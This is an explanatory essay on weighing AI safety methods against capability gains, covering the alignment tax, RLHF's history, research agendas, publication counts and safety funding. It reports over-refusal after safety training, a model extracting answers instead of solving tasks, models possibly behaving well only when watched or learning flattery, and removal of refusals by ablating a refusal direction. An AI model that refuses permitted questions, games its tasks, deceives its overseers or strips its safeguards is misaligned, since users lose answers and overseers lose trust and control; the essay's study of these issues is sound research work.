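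Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to measure how far a method moves a safety metric and how far it moves measures that correlate with general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. Language models also need a test for over-refusal, because exam questions rarely sound dangerous and so won't reveal when a method only makes a model refuse more.

A careful version of the test has four steps.

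1. Make two copies of one base model.
2. Apply the safety method to one copy. If the method involves extra training, give the other copy the same amount of ordinary training, so that training as such can't explain a difference.
3. Run the same safety, capability and over-refusal tests on both copies, with the same prompts, tools and scoring rules.
4. Repeat the experiment with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, to see how much the results vary by chance.

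Repeating the tests matters because safety methods often reduce capability only slightly. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point drop could easily be due to chance.

Many studies skip the second step's control and only compare the model before and after. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) trained a model to decline questions it couldn't answer, then had two other models rate its helpfulness from 1 to 10. One rater's average went from 5.56 to 5.54 and the other's from 8.62 to 8.61, so the training barely reduced helpfulness on the tested tasks, which included summaries and creative writing. The test left out factual questions, though. They need a separate check because a model that has learned to abstain is most likely to decline them even when it could answer correctly.

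Some safety methods make it easy to compare a model's capability with and without them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) left the model's weights unchanged and put 14 fictional conversations before each request to demonstrate how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant behaves. Small models did worse on coding and language tests with this 4,600-word prompt, presumably because it confused them, while large models did about equally well with or without it. The comparison is much harder for *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic data to the pre-training mix. No earlier version of the model exists without that data, so a researcher has to do a second pre-training run that leaves it out.

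Outsiders often can't get the version of a released model from before its safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares how much safety training reduces performance in different languages, makes a substitute by undoing part of the training. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. The study alters the weights of four open models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, to remove that direction, so the models stop refusing but keep most of their capabilities. Other effects of safety training remain in both the original and altered models, so comparing them measures the effect of refusal rather than of safety training as a whole.

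### Gain beyond the trend

The test produces a change in safety, Δ*S*, and a change in capability, Δ*C*. Whether the method made differential progress depends on the usual trend between the two. If each point of capability normally comes with 0.8 points of safety, then

gain beyond trend = Δ*S* − 0.8 × Δ*C*.

| | Change in safety | Change in capability | Safety expected from the trend | Gain beyond trend |
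|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | +20 | −1 | −0.8 | 20.8 |
| Method B | +20 | +15 | +12 | 8 |

A developer could issue the same press release for either method, but could have gotten more than half of B's improvement by training a bigger model.

The calculation assumes that 0.8 is the right slope for this model. If the true slope were 1.2, B's gain would fall to 2 points, and if it were 0.4, the gain would rise to 14. A's gain would stay between 20.4 and 21.2 points in either case. So a method that barely changes capability is much easier to evaluate, whatever one thinks of spillover. The slope comes from comparing different models, so a third factor such as release date may explain part of it. The calculation also assumes that 15 points of capability from method B would bring as much safety as 15 points from a larger model, and that a point represents the same difference at the top of the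 scale as in the middle.

The formula gives some perverse results when used alone. A method that left safety unchanged and lowered capability by 25 points would score a gain of 20. Where safety normally worsens as capability rises, as with sycophancy in the 2024 models, a method scores higher if it also raises capability. With a slope of −0.5, method B would score 27.5 and method A 19.5. Researchers should publish the raw changes in safety and capability next to the adjusted figure.

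### The alignment tax

The capability point that method A gives up is an alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a subtraction,

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after),

where Φ is a model's score on a set of general tests. If the result is negative, the safety method has raised capability.

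Lost performance is only one kind of alignment tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's early work on human feedback, also counts development costs, such as researchers' time and payments to human raters, and the time needed to make a pre-trained model aligned enough to deploy. A method might leave a model's scores unchanged but delay its release by two months. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there is no tax, while at the maximum tax, aligning a system means losing all of its performance.

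Most methods can be applied more or less strongly, so each has a trade-off curve between safety and capability. A hypothetical method might raise safety from 50 to 70 while losing 1 point of capability, to 80 while losing 4, and to 85 while losing 15. A worse method applied gently can easily lose less capability than a better method applied strongly. A fair way to compare methods is to measure how much capability each keeps at the same level of safety and the same rate of over-refusal.

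*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tries to improve the curve itself. A training step moves a model's weights in some direction, *g*. The method estimates the direction *u* in which a small step would change the model's performance on ordinary reference data, and removes that part of the step. In the simplest case, with *u* of length 1, the new step is

*g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *u*)*u*.

If *g* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), the step becomes (0, 4). This step can still improve safety and, to a first approximation, doesn't change general performance. The approximation gets worse as steps get larger or add up, and it covers only abilities that the reference data represent.

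### What current methods cost

Recent sources disagree about whether the safety tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as inevitable. Among other evidence, it cites an experiment in which Huang and colleagues used two safety datasets to fine-tune a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The dataset that improved safety more also reduced capability more. Two datasets give only two points on a curve, and they may have differed in quality as well as strength. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several lines of evidence on the tax and concludes that they measure different things under particular conditions. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

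*The Alignment Veto* (2025) shows that whether alignment training appears to reduce capability can depend on whether researchers count refusals as a loss. It tested 26 models on cultural knowledge, with questions in three tiers. Base models rarely refused any questions, while most models with alignment training refused the sensitive third tier more often than the second, though the two frontier models did not. On the sensitive questions that models answered, the average accuracy score was higher after alignment training, at 0.658 for fully instruction-tuned models compared with 0.476 for base models. The study concludes that alignment training suppresses what models express without damaging their knowledge.

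That conclusion is plausible, but a model's accuracy on the questions it answers can rise even as it gives users fewer correct answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 sensitive questions right. After safety training it refuses 30, half of which it would have got right. It now answers 45 of 70 correctly, so its accuracy has risen from 60% to 64%, but users get 15 fewer correct answers. Base models are also poor at following instructions, which may explain part of their low score.

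*The Alignment Veto* found almost no link between a model's size and its tax (a rank correlation of 0.17), but with only 17 models, the true correlation could easily be zero or 0.5. Askell and colleagues had found a tax only in small models, but they measured performance on ordinary tasks. A large model can keep all its skill at coding while refusing too many questions about religion.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports only a marginal effect on general capability and says minor changes should remove it. It also counts complexity as part of the tax, and notes that its method needs no new algorithm or architecture. If these results hold for other models, some safety methods now reduce capability very little and add little complexity. But most of this evidence comes from open models. The developer of a closed model could test this much better because it has the version from before safety training.

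### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began as alignment research and became part of how companies train commercial chatbots. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explains why he worked on it from 2017 to 2020. He believed that the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from AI, and train it on their judgements. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this impractical because human judgements cost too much. He wanted to prove them wrong and then build more ambitious methods on it. The first experiments trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and by 2019 his colleagues at OpenAI had applied the method to language models.

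In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each prompt. The team trained a reward model on these rankings to predict how much people will like an answer, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

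Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The safety results were mixed. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, but it produced about 25% less toxic text when told to be respectful. Without that instruction its text was no less toxic than GPT-3's, and when told to be toxic it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

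Whether InstructGPT lost or gained capability relative to GPT-3 depends on the test. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on public datasets for reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. But classification and question answering, the tasks such datasets favour, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used the models for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%, and InstructGPT was vastly better at these. An evaluator who used only the public datasets would have recorded a small drop in performance and missed one of the period's largest gains in usefulness.

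The team also found that the size of the trade-off depends on the technique. Penalising the model more heavily for straying from its starting point made it much worse at pleasing the raters and never fully recovered the lost reading scores. Mixing some of the original pre-training data into the reinforcement learning worked better. At one setting, it reversed the losses on the two reading datasets used for this test, with hardly any loss of reward. The final models still lagged behind GPT-3 on some datasets but beat it on HellaSwag, a common-sense test.

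InstructGPT also took little compute to train. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. That conclusion is a good argument for alignment work, but it also describes capability spillover fairly exactly.

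Some of the gain came from making existing abilities easier to use. GPT-3 could do many of the same tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully, and with a good prompt it lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time rather than 85%. RLHF had changed how the model tended to respond to instructions more than it had changed what the model could do. This distinction hardly matters to a customer, but it matters a great deal to someone worried about dangerous abilities, because a skilled attacker could already have extracted them from GPT-3.

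*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that RLHF severely lowered small models' scores on a wide range of tests. For models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised scores on tests without worked examples and made little difference on tests with a few. It also made models trained on code better at programming. The paper called these improvements "alignment bonuses".

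### The dispute over its net effect

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in November 2022. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, when Christiano published his defence of his work on RLHF. He argued that researchers can't study the deeper flaws of a basic alignment method until somebody builds it, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He thought imitation learning, which means training on good examples, worked nearly as well. He added that holding back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt jump. He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

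A critic replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion in AI investment. Apart from Anthropic, which had hired many of the same people, no other capability-focused lab had a working RLHF system. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become.

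Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic was assuming total AI investment of $200–500 billion, so $10 billion in new investment was an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano accepted that figure. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into advanced AI. Both estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of RLHF alone would be smaller.

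Other commenters looked for natural experiments, but none held the model fixed. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated examples and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF, but it may also have used different data for the two. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly that the critic called it commercially unviable and took this as evidence that RLHF had no good substitute. But outsiders were only guessing that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and another commenter thought the company had trained the chatbot poorly.

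The InstructGPT study offers a better comparison because it started from the same base model and used the same pool of raters. Training on good examples did clearly better than prompting GPT-3 well, and RLHF did clearly better still. This counts against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, at least for quality as judged by raters. The study doesn't show how many fewer people would have used a ChatGPT trained by imitation.

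The safety side of the account is also open to challenge. One objection in *Compendium of problems with RLHF* is that the method rewards whatever a rater finds convincing, true or not, and so may teach models to flatter or deceive. If that is right, raters' scores improve partly because the models have become more persuasive. Christiano answers that researchers can still study this failure by training models without RLHF or with deliberately weak raters.

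### Spillover from interpretability and oversight

Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, can make misuse easier in ways that a before-and-after capability test would miss. The discovery that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal helped researchers understand safety training, and *Who Pays More for Safety?* uses it to measure the drawbacks of that training. The same discovery also gives anyone with a model's weights an easy way to remove its refusals, which makes the model more useful to criminals but hardly changes its exam scores. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that such findings come from particular model families, and that locating refusal does not prove that safety as a whole is a filter that can be removed.

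In research on scalable oversight, capability gains are hard to avoid. If an oversight method let ordinary people grade advanced science, a developer could also use it as a cheap way to train models to do better science. Christiano lists training AI to give more correct answers where people can't easily judge them among the alignment work he is most excited about, and success there would show up as higher accuracy. To isolate the safety benefit, researchers would have to separate cases where the model learned something new from cases where it stopped withholding or misreporting knowledge it already had.

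### Whether to avoid spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika think cautious researchers should choose methods that leave general capability roughly unchanged. They suggest working on honesty and calibration rather than truthfulness as a whole, which also includes accuracy. They also suggest working on lasting human values rather than what users want from a product. Ren and colleagues are also suspicious of preference training, because scores for pleasing users closely follow capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the argument that a well-meaning laboratory must advance capability to stay ahead of worse ones. They doubt any laboratory could reliably keep such a lead, and suspect the same resources would do more good in safety research.

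Other researchers consider whether developers will adopt a method. Ouyang and colleagues warn that developers may not use a technique with a high alignment tax, and that a large tax would push customers towards more capable but unaligned models. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* compares an aligned system with its rivals on performance, cost and how soon it can be ready. It suggests, for example, that an advanced AI trained to have human values might perform very well at a reasonable cost but take too long to get working. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, summarises Christiano's alternative, which is to reduce the tax and also to get developers to accept it, by persuading them or helping them coordinate.

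These two positions conflict less than they appear to. Hendrycks and Mazeika also want safety features to reduce capability less, so that future developers will include them. Competition requires only that a safe model be about as good as an unsafe one, so a method that neither lowers nor raises capability would satisfy both positions. They disagree about methods like B, which developers will adopt eagerly because they raise capability.

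Christiano would judge such methods by what would have happened without them. One commenter objected that if companies would have invented RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that most effects in science and engineering come from doing things sooner. This reasoning has to apply to both safety and capability gains. If rivals would have reached method B's extra 15 points of capability by other means within three months, its capability spillover lasts three months. Its extra 8 points of safety count for longer only if nobody else would have found them in that time.

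## Who sets the research agenda, and what gets published

Whether a safety method would have appeared anyway depends on what other researchers are working on. People write research agendas to influence that. They name the problems they consider important, and good agendas also describe experiments that strangers can run.

### Turning a worry into an experiment

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) started from the worry that a machine pursuing a goal might damage something its designer forgot to mention. They imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. The designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but it could break many other things in an office, so the researchers looked for a general penalty on side effects.

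The simplest penalty is the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *sᵢ*, and its starting state, *s*₀. A robot trained this way would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. Another idea is to penalise the robot for having influence, measured by how much information its choice of action carries about the future. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes would count as only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone.

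None of these penalties works as it stands, but each fails in a way that other researchers can try to fix. Amodei and colleagues also suggested experiments, such as training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and trying to keep its confidence accurate on noisy or accented speech without making the recogniser worse at the original task.

Other researchers later built a set of simple simulated worlds called AI Safety Gridworlds. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one of the tasks, which is to get from one place to another without leaving the world in an irreversible state. Once the worry about the vase had a name and a test, a student could write a thesis on it, a reviewer could compare the thesis with earlier work, and a funder could invite proposals.

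### Four agendas in ten years

The 2016 agenda was partly a reaction to an older tradition. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, dates the first formal work to the 2000s, when researchers used decision theory to study how a perfectly rational machine would behave. Amodei and colleagues described the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in that tradition, as more philosophical than their own and little concerned with modern machine learning. They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today" that mattered for the leading systems of the time, and thought discussions of superintelligence tended to become imprecise.

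*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the list five years later. Two of the four researchers, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the first list. The paper focused on problems that greater capability would probably make worse, or that would get harder during the 2020s for other reasons.

They also framed the problems for academics, many of whom, Hendrycks later explained, would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk [PAIS #5]*, presented many of the same problems in terms of that risk and rated each by its importance, neglectedness and how easy it would be to make progress.

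The next two agendas came from conferences in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) combined proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and 13 other sources, including companies and government institutes. A committee circulated a draft, participants commented over several rounds, and the final version kept the points of broad agreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updated the first agenda after a second conference.

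| Agenda | Who chose the problems | Main headings |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley | Side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, changed conditions |
| 2021 | Four researchers from Google, OpenAI and Berkeley | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety |
| 2025 | A committee of eight, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries | Risk assessment, development, control |
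| 2026 | A committee of 14, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries | Risk assessment, development, control, societal resilience |

Between the 2016 and 2021 agendas, side effects and reward hacking (earning a reward by a trick that defeats its purpose) became parts of alignment, and safe exploration and scalable oversight lost their separate headings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the later agenda defines safety more broadly, adding monitoring and the effects of a system's surroundings. New technology prompted some of the additions. GPT-3 had learned arithmetic without being deliberately taught it, so Hendrycks and colleagues wanted tools to search models for abilities their makers didn't know about. They also wanted ways to find backdoors, such as one that makes a face-recognition system admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

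The 2025 agenda treated society's resilience to AI failures as a small part of control. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann made it a main heading because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also gave new priority to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and to models that undermine oversight. A companion report added ten principles for managing AI agents. Metrology, the science of precise, repeatable measurement, lost the separate heading it had in 2025, even though the 2026 report still criticizes the quality of benchmarks.

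A consensus of this size has more authority with governments than a paper by four people. But a problem that only a few participants take seriously is likely to drop out, and a list that includes almost everybody's work gives a funder little help in deciding what to cut. The 2026 version partly makes up for this with a guide to the most urgent research in seven policy areas. For sexual abuse images of children, it describes the science as comparatively mature and the main difficulty as getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. Casper and Mindermann say more generally that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, a better research agenda would not have helped much.

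### Rules for choosing problems

Researchers can set an agenda by reasoning back from a catastrophe, fixing failures that people have already seen, or picking problems that larger models won't solve. Most agendas combine these approaches, which can lead to very different priorities.

The best argument for reasoning back from a catastrophe is that nobody can learn from a mistake that ends everything. Hendrycks and colleagues add that safety work achieves less if it starts late. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The internet began as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not fixed that. Flaws in solutions also take time to find. A supposed proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review in the nineteenth century, and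 nobody found the mistake for years.

An imagined catastrophe may involve a machine that nobody builds. Much of the early theory concerned ideal rational agents, but the leading systems turned out to be neural networks trained on text. In 2024 MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy. Researchers who study imagined systems also get little feedback that would reveal their mistakes. Still, researchers can anticipate real problems. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues worried that a cleaning robot might cover up messes instead of removing them, and ten years later METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting answers instead of solving its tasks. Amodei and colleagues had anticipated the problem by thinking about how training goes wrong, without relying on a catastrophe scenario.

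Even people who share the same fears give some dangers more attention than others. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) matches research agendas to the problems that superintelligence might pose. It lists 13 agendas for the danger that such a system could hack the software supervising it, and three for the danger that somebody else deploys an unsafe one first. The number of agendas is a poor measure of effort, and competition between developers may be more a political problem than an engineering one. But technical researchers are badly placed to work on some possible causes of a catastrophe.

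Fixing observed failures avoids most of the guesswork. The problem definitely exists, researchers can test a remedy on real cases, and people benefit soon. Many of the changes in the 2026 consensus take this approach, responding to cyberattacks, fake nude images and suicides in which chatbots played a part. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) suggests using lawsuits to decide what needs study, because they are early signs of harm that companies have not dealt with.

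Waiting for incidents means that somebody has to get hurt first. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose unsafe design led to two crashes that killed 346 people, and to the general habit of writing safety rules after a disaster. Some failures are also hard to detect. Volkswagen sold cars designed to get past emissions tests, and a capable model might likewise behave well only when someone is watching. A programme that waits for incidents would discover such a model late or not at all.

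The remaining rule is named after the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computing power keep overtaking methods built on human insight. adamk and colleagues applied this to safety, which implies that researchers should leave a problem alone if growth in capability will solve it anyway. The rule is appealing because safety researchers are few compared with the people making models more capable, and it would be a waste for them to spend years on a problem that the next model fixes.

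Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a checklist that helps researchers apply the rule before they have any data. Researchers using it explain how their work improves safety more than general capability, then argue the other side by describing how it might speed up capability. They also consider whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill they are studying. If educated people are much better at it, a more capable model probably will be too.

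But even experts find it hard to predict which problems scale will solve. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues argued for working on honesty partly because language models repeated more misconceptions as they grew. That trend later reversed on TruthfulQA.

The rule also leaves out the harm a failure does before larger models fix it. Suppose one failure harms 1,000 people a month and larger models will fix it in two years. A project that fixes it in six months spares 18,000 people. Suppose another failure harms 100 people a month and no larger model will ever fix it. Fixing that one would take 15 years to spare as many people, counted from the date of the fix. Under the bitter lesson, the second project takes priority, which is right only if the second failure would otherwise last a very long time or get much worse.

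Some researchers would rather spread the work across several approaches than concentrate on one. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem and that safety will need several layers of defence. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same argument to support pursuing all four of their problems. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through, but many more could if the safeguards share a weakness. Spreading the work also protects the field against bad forecasts, which every one of these rules is exposed to, but it doesn't determine how much work each problem should get.

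### What the main conferences accept

A classification published in 2026 used a language model to label papers from their titles and abstracts. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, and labelled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, though the 2026 figures so far include only ICLR and ICML. More than 40% of all the safety papers date from 2026.

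| Subject | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Control | 9 |

The four largest subjects account for 73% of the papers. Control, which here means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, accounts for nine papers, or 0.4%. The Singapore agendas use the word more broadly, for monitoring systems and intervening after they are built, so this small count doesn't show that researchers ignored a third of the 2025 consensus.

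The distribution does suggest limits to what an agenda can achieve. Interpretability has been the largest subject since 2023, when it overtook adversarial robustness, yet neither the 2016 nor the 2021 agenda gave it a main heading. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, led much of the early work on interpretability, and his results may have influenced researchers more than the agenda did. It probably also helped that a student can study the inner workings of a small open model without much money.

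Most of the growth comes from people outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on a list of those active in safety. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose full text was available had such a link. Over the whole period, 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight. These counts miss some connections, and an acknowledgement doesn't show how much money the funder gave or whether the authors would have done the work without it.

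### Why another count finds only 2%

In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. These made up only about 2% of all AI research, although their number grew by 312% over the period.

Most of the gap between 2% and 8.3% comes from the different years the two figures cover. If 999 papers made up 8.3% of the 2026 total, the conferences accepted about 12,000 papers that year. That leaves 1,329 safety papers among roughly 43,800 from 2019 to 2025, or 3%. ETO's data also end before 2024, when the share at the conferences rose especially fast.

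The remaining difference is harder to interpret because the two counts differ in ways that should have opposite effects. ETO uses a very broad definition of safety that includes security and related concerns, while the conference classification puts truthfulness, reliability and fairness in separate categories. That should make ETO's share higher. But ETO measures safety as a share of all AI research in a collection of hundreds of millions of articles, and much of that research is presumably applied work in which safety seldom comes up, which probably lowers the share. The 2% and 3% figures therefore do not reliably confirm each other.

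Newer data from ETO, for 2019 to 2024, show where the articles come from but give no overall share. Researchers at American organisations contributed to 21% of the articles and researchers at Chinese organisations to 12%. Chinese output grew by 365% over those years and American output by 66%. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so the Chinese figures are probably too low.

### What companies study

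Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five large AI companies and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper by the share of its authors at each institution, so a company with two of four authors got credit for half a paper.

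By this measure, 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were on safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while research on bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks in everyday use, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and made-up answers. They found such words in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

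| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 24 | 28 |
| Influence on behaviour, such as flattery or addiction | 6 | 16 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks. But the 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which aren't about safety, so it doesn't mean that 96% of safety research ignored everyday use. The keyword search also misses papers that use other words and counts some that aren't about safety, including about three quarters of the medical papers it finds. The difference between companies and universities is also small, so profit can't be the whole explanation.

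Strauss and colleagues propose several causes. Companies have little reason to publish evidence that could help someone sue them. Concern about existential risk draws attention to the model itself rather than to the products built around it. Companies also own the records of how people use these systems, so outsiders lack the data to study the subject. Strauss and colleagues don't test these explanations against each other, though the lack of data would help explain why universities do only slightly better. They recommend giving independent researchers controlled access to usage records, with legal protection for the companies that share them.

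Companies also have influence out of proportion to the number of papers they publish. They published fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities, but those papers received about 120,000 citations, compared with about 79,000 for the universities' papers. A single paper can change these totals substantially. The main InstructGPT paper, with about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from the data, and including it would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

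### What laboratories keep to themselves

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to estimate the share of safety research at three companies from what they post on their own websites. He collected 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, and had a language model judge from the titles which were about safety. The share rose over time at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

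Readers quickly found problems. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had apparently missed. DeepMind does a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models and can publish it freely, which lowers its safety share. The most serious objection was that laboratories rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable, so nobody can tell from their publications how they divide their effort. Finke had expected successful results to appear after about six months, but the commenter who raised the objection replied that most never do.

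Selective publication could greatly distort how much of a laboratory's work appears to be about safety. If a laboratory completes 80 capability projects and 20 safety projects in a year, and publishes eight papers from the capability work and 16 from the safety work, safety accounts for two-thirds of its publications but only a fifth of its projects. If it then stops publishing capability work, safety's share of its publications rises to 100% without any new safety research. Something like this may already be affecting the data. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite a report that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

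Conference counts miss much safety research because it appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts. The nine papers on control therefore probably understate the work on it, by an unknown amount. A count also gives a year's work by 20 people the same weight as a student's summer project, and doesn't show whether a developer ever used the result.

A research direction can disappear from the safety literature because it succeeded. The number of preprints matching a search for reinforcement learning from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The method began as safety research, but someone sorting those papers by title and abstract would put many of them under general capability.

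## Money, staff and computing power for safety research

Labeling problems distort counts of safety papers, and they also affect figures for the money, staff and computing power that go into safety research. Companies seldom publish what they spend on safety, funders differ in what they count as safety research, and many researchers spend only part of their time on it. Some of the best-known figures come from one person's spreadsheet or from a reporter's unnamed sources.

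### Money

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 alone it committed about as much as in all of 2025.

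*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers and donors, lists eleven funders. Its estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though the totals may count some money twice because the funders also give to each other.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | Broad; finds most grants through its own research |
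| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Mainly advises large donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| SFF (funded by Jaan Tallinn) | $35M | $30M | Restrictions on AI, such as speed limits and off-switches |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Academic research |

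Several of these numbers are guesses. For Longview, the bulletin doubled the increase in a running total on Longview's website between December and June. For the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, it started from $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes. Even the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $49 million above Coefficient Giving's own, probably because the bulletin added up the public grants of two funds with a somewhat different scope.

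The definition of safety can change a total more than any of these guesses. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas of work, only one of which is the safety of AI models. If the four areas split the $250 million equally, model safety would get about $62 million, which would also have to pay for independent testing and industry standards.

The British government's October 2026 announcement of about £600 million to counter threats from AI has the same difficulty. UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats* reports that £120 million of it goes to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models and pays for research. Other parts go to a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, to investment in robotics and manufacturing companies, and to an academy for chip design, which may be a good idea but does not make models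 safer.

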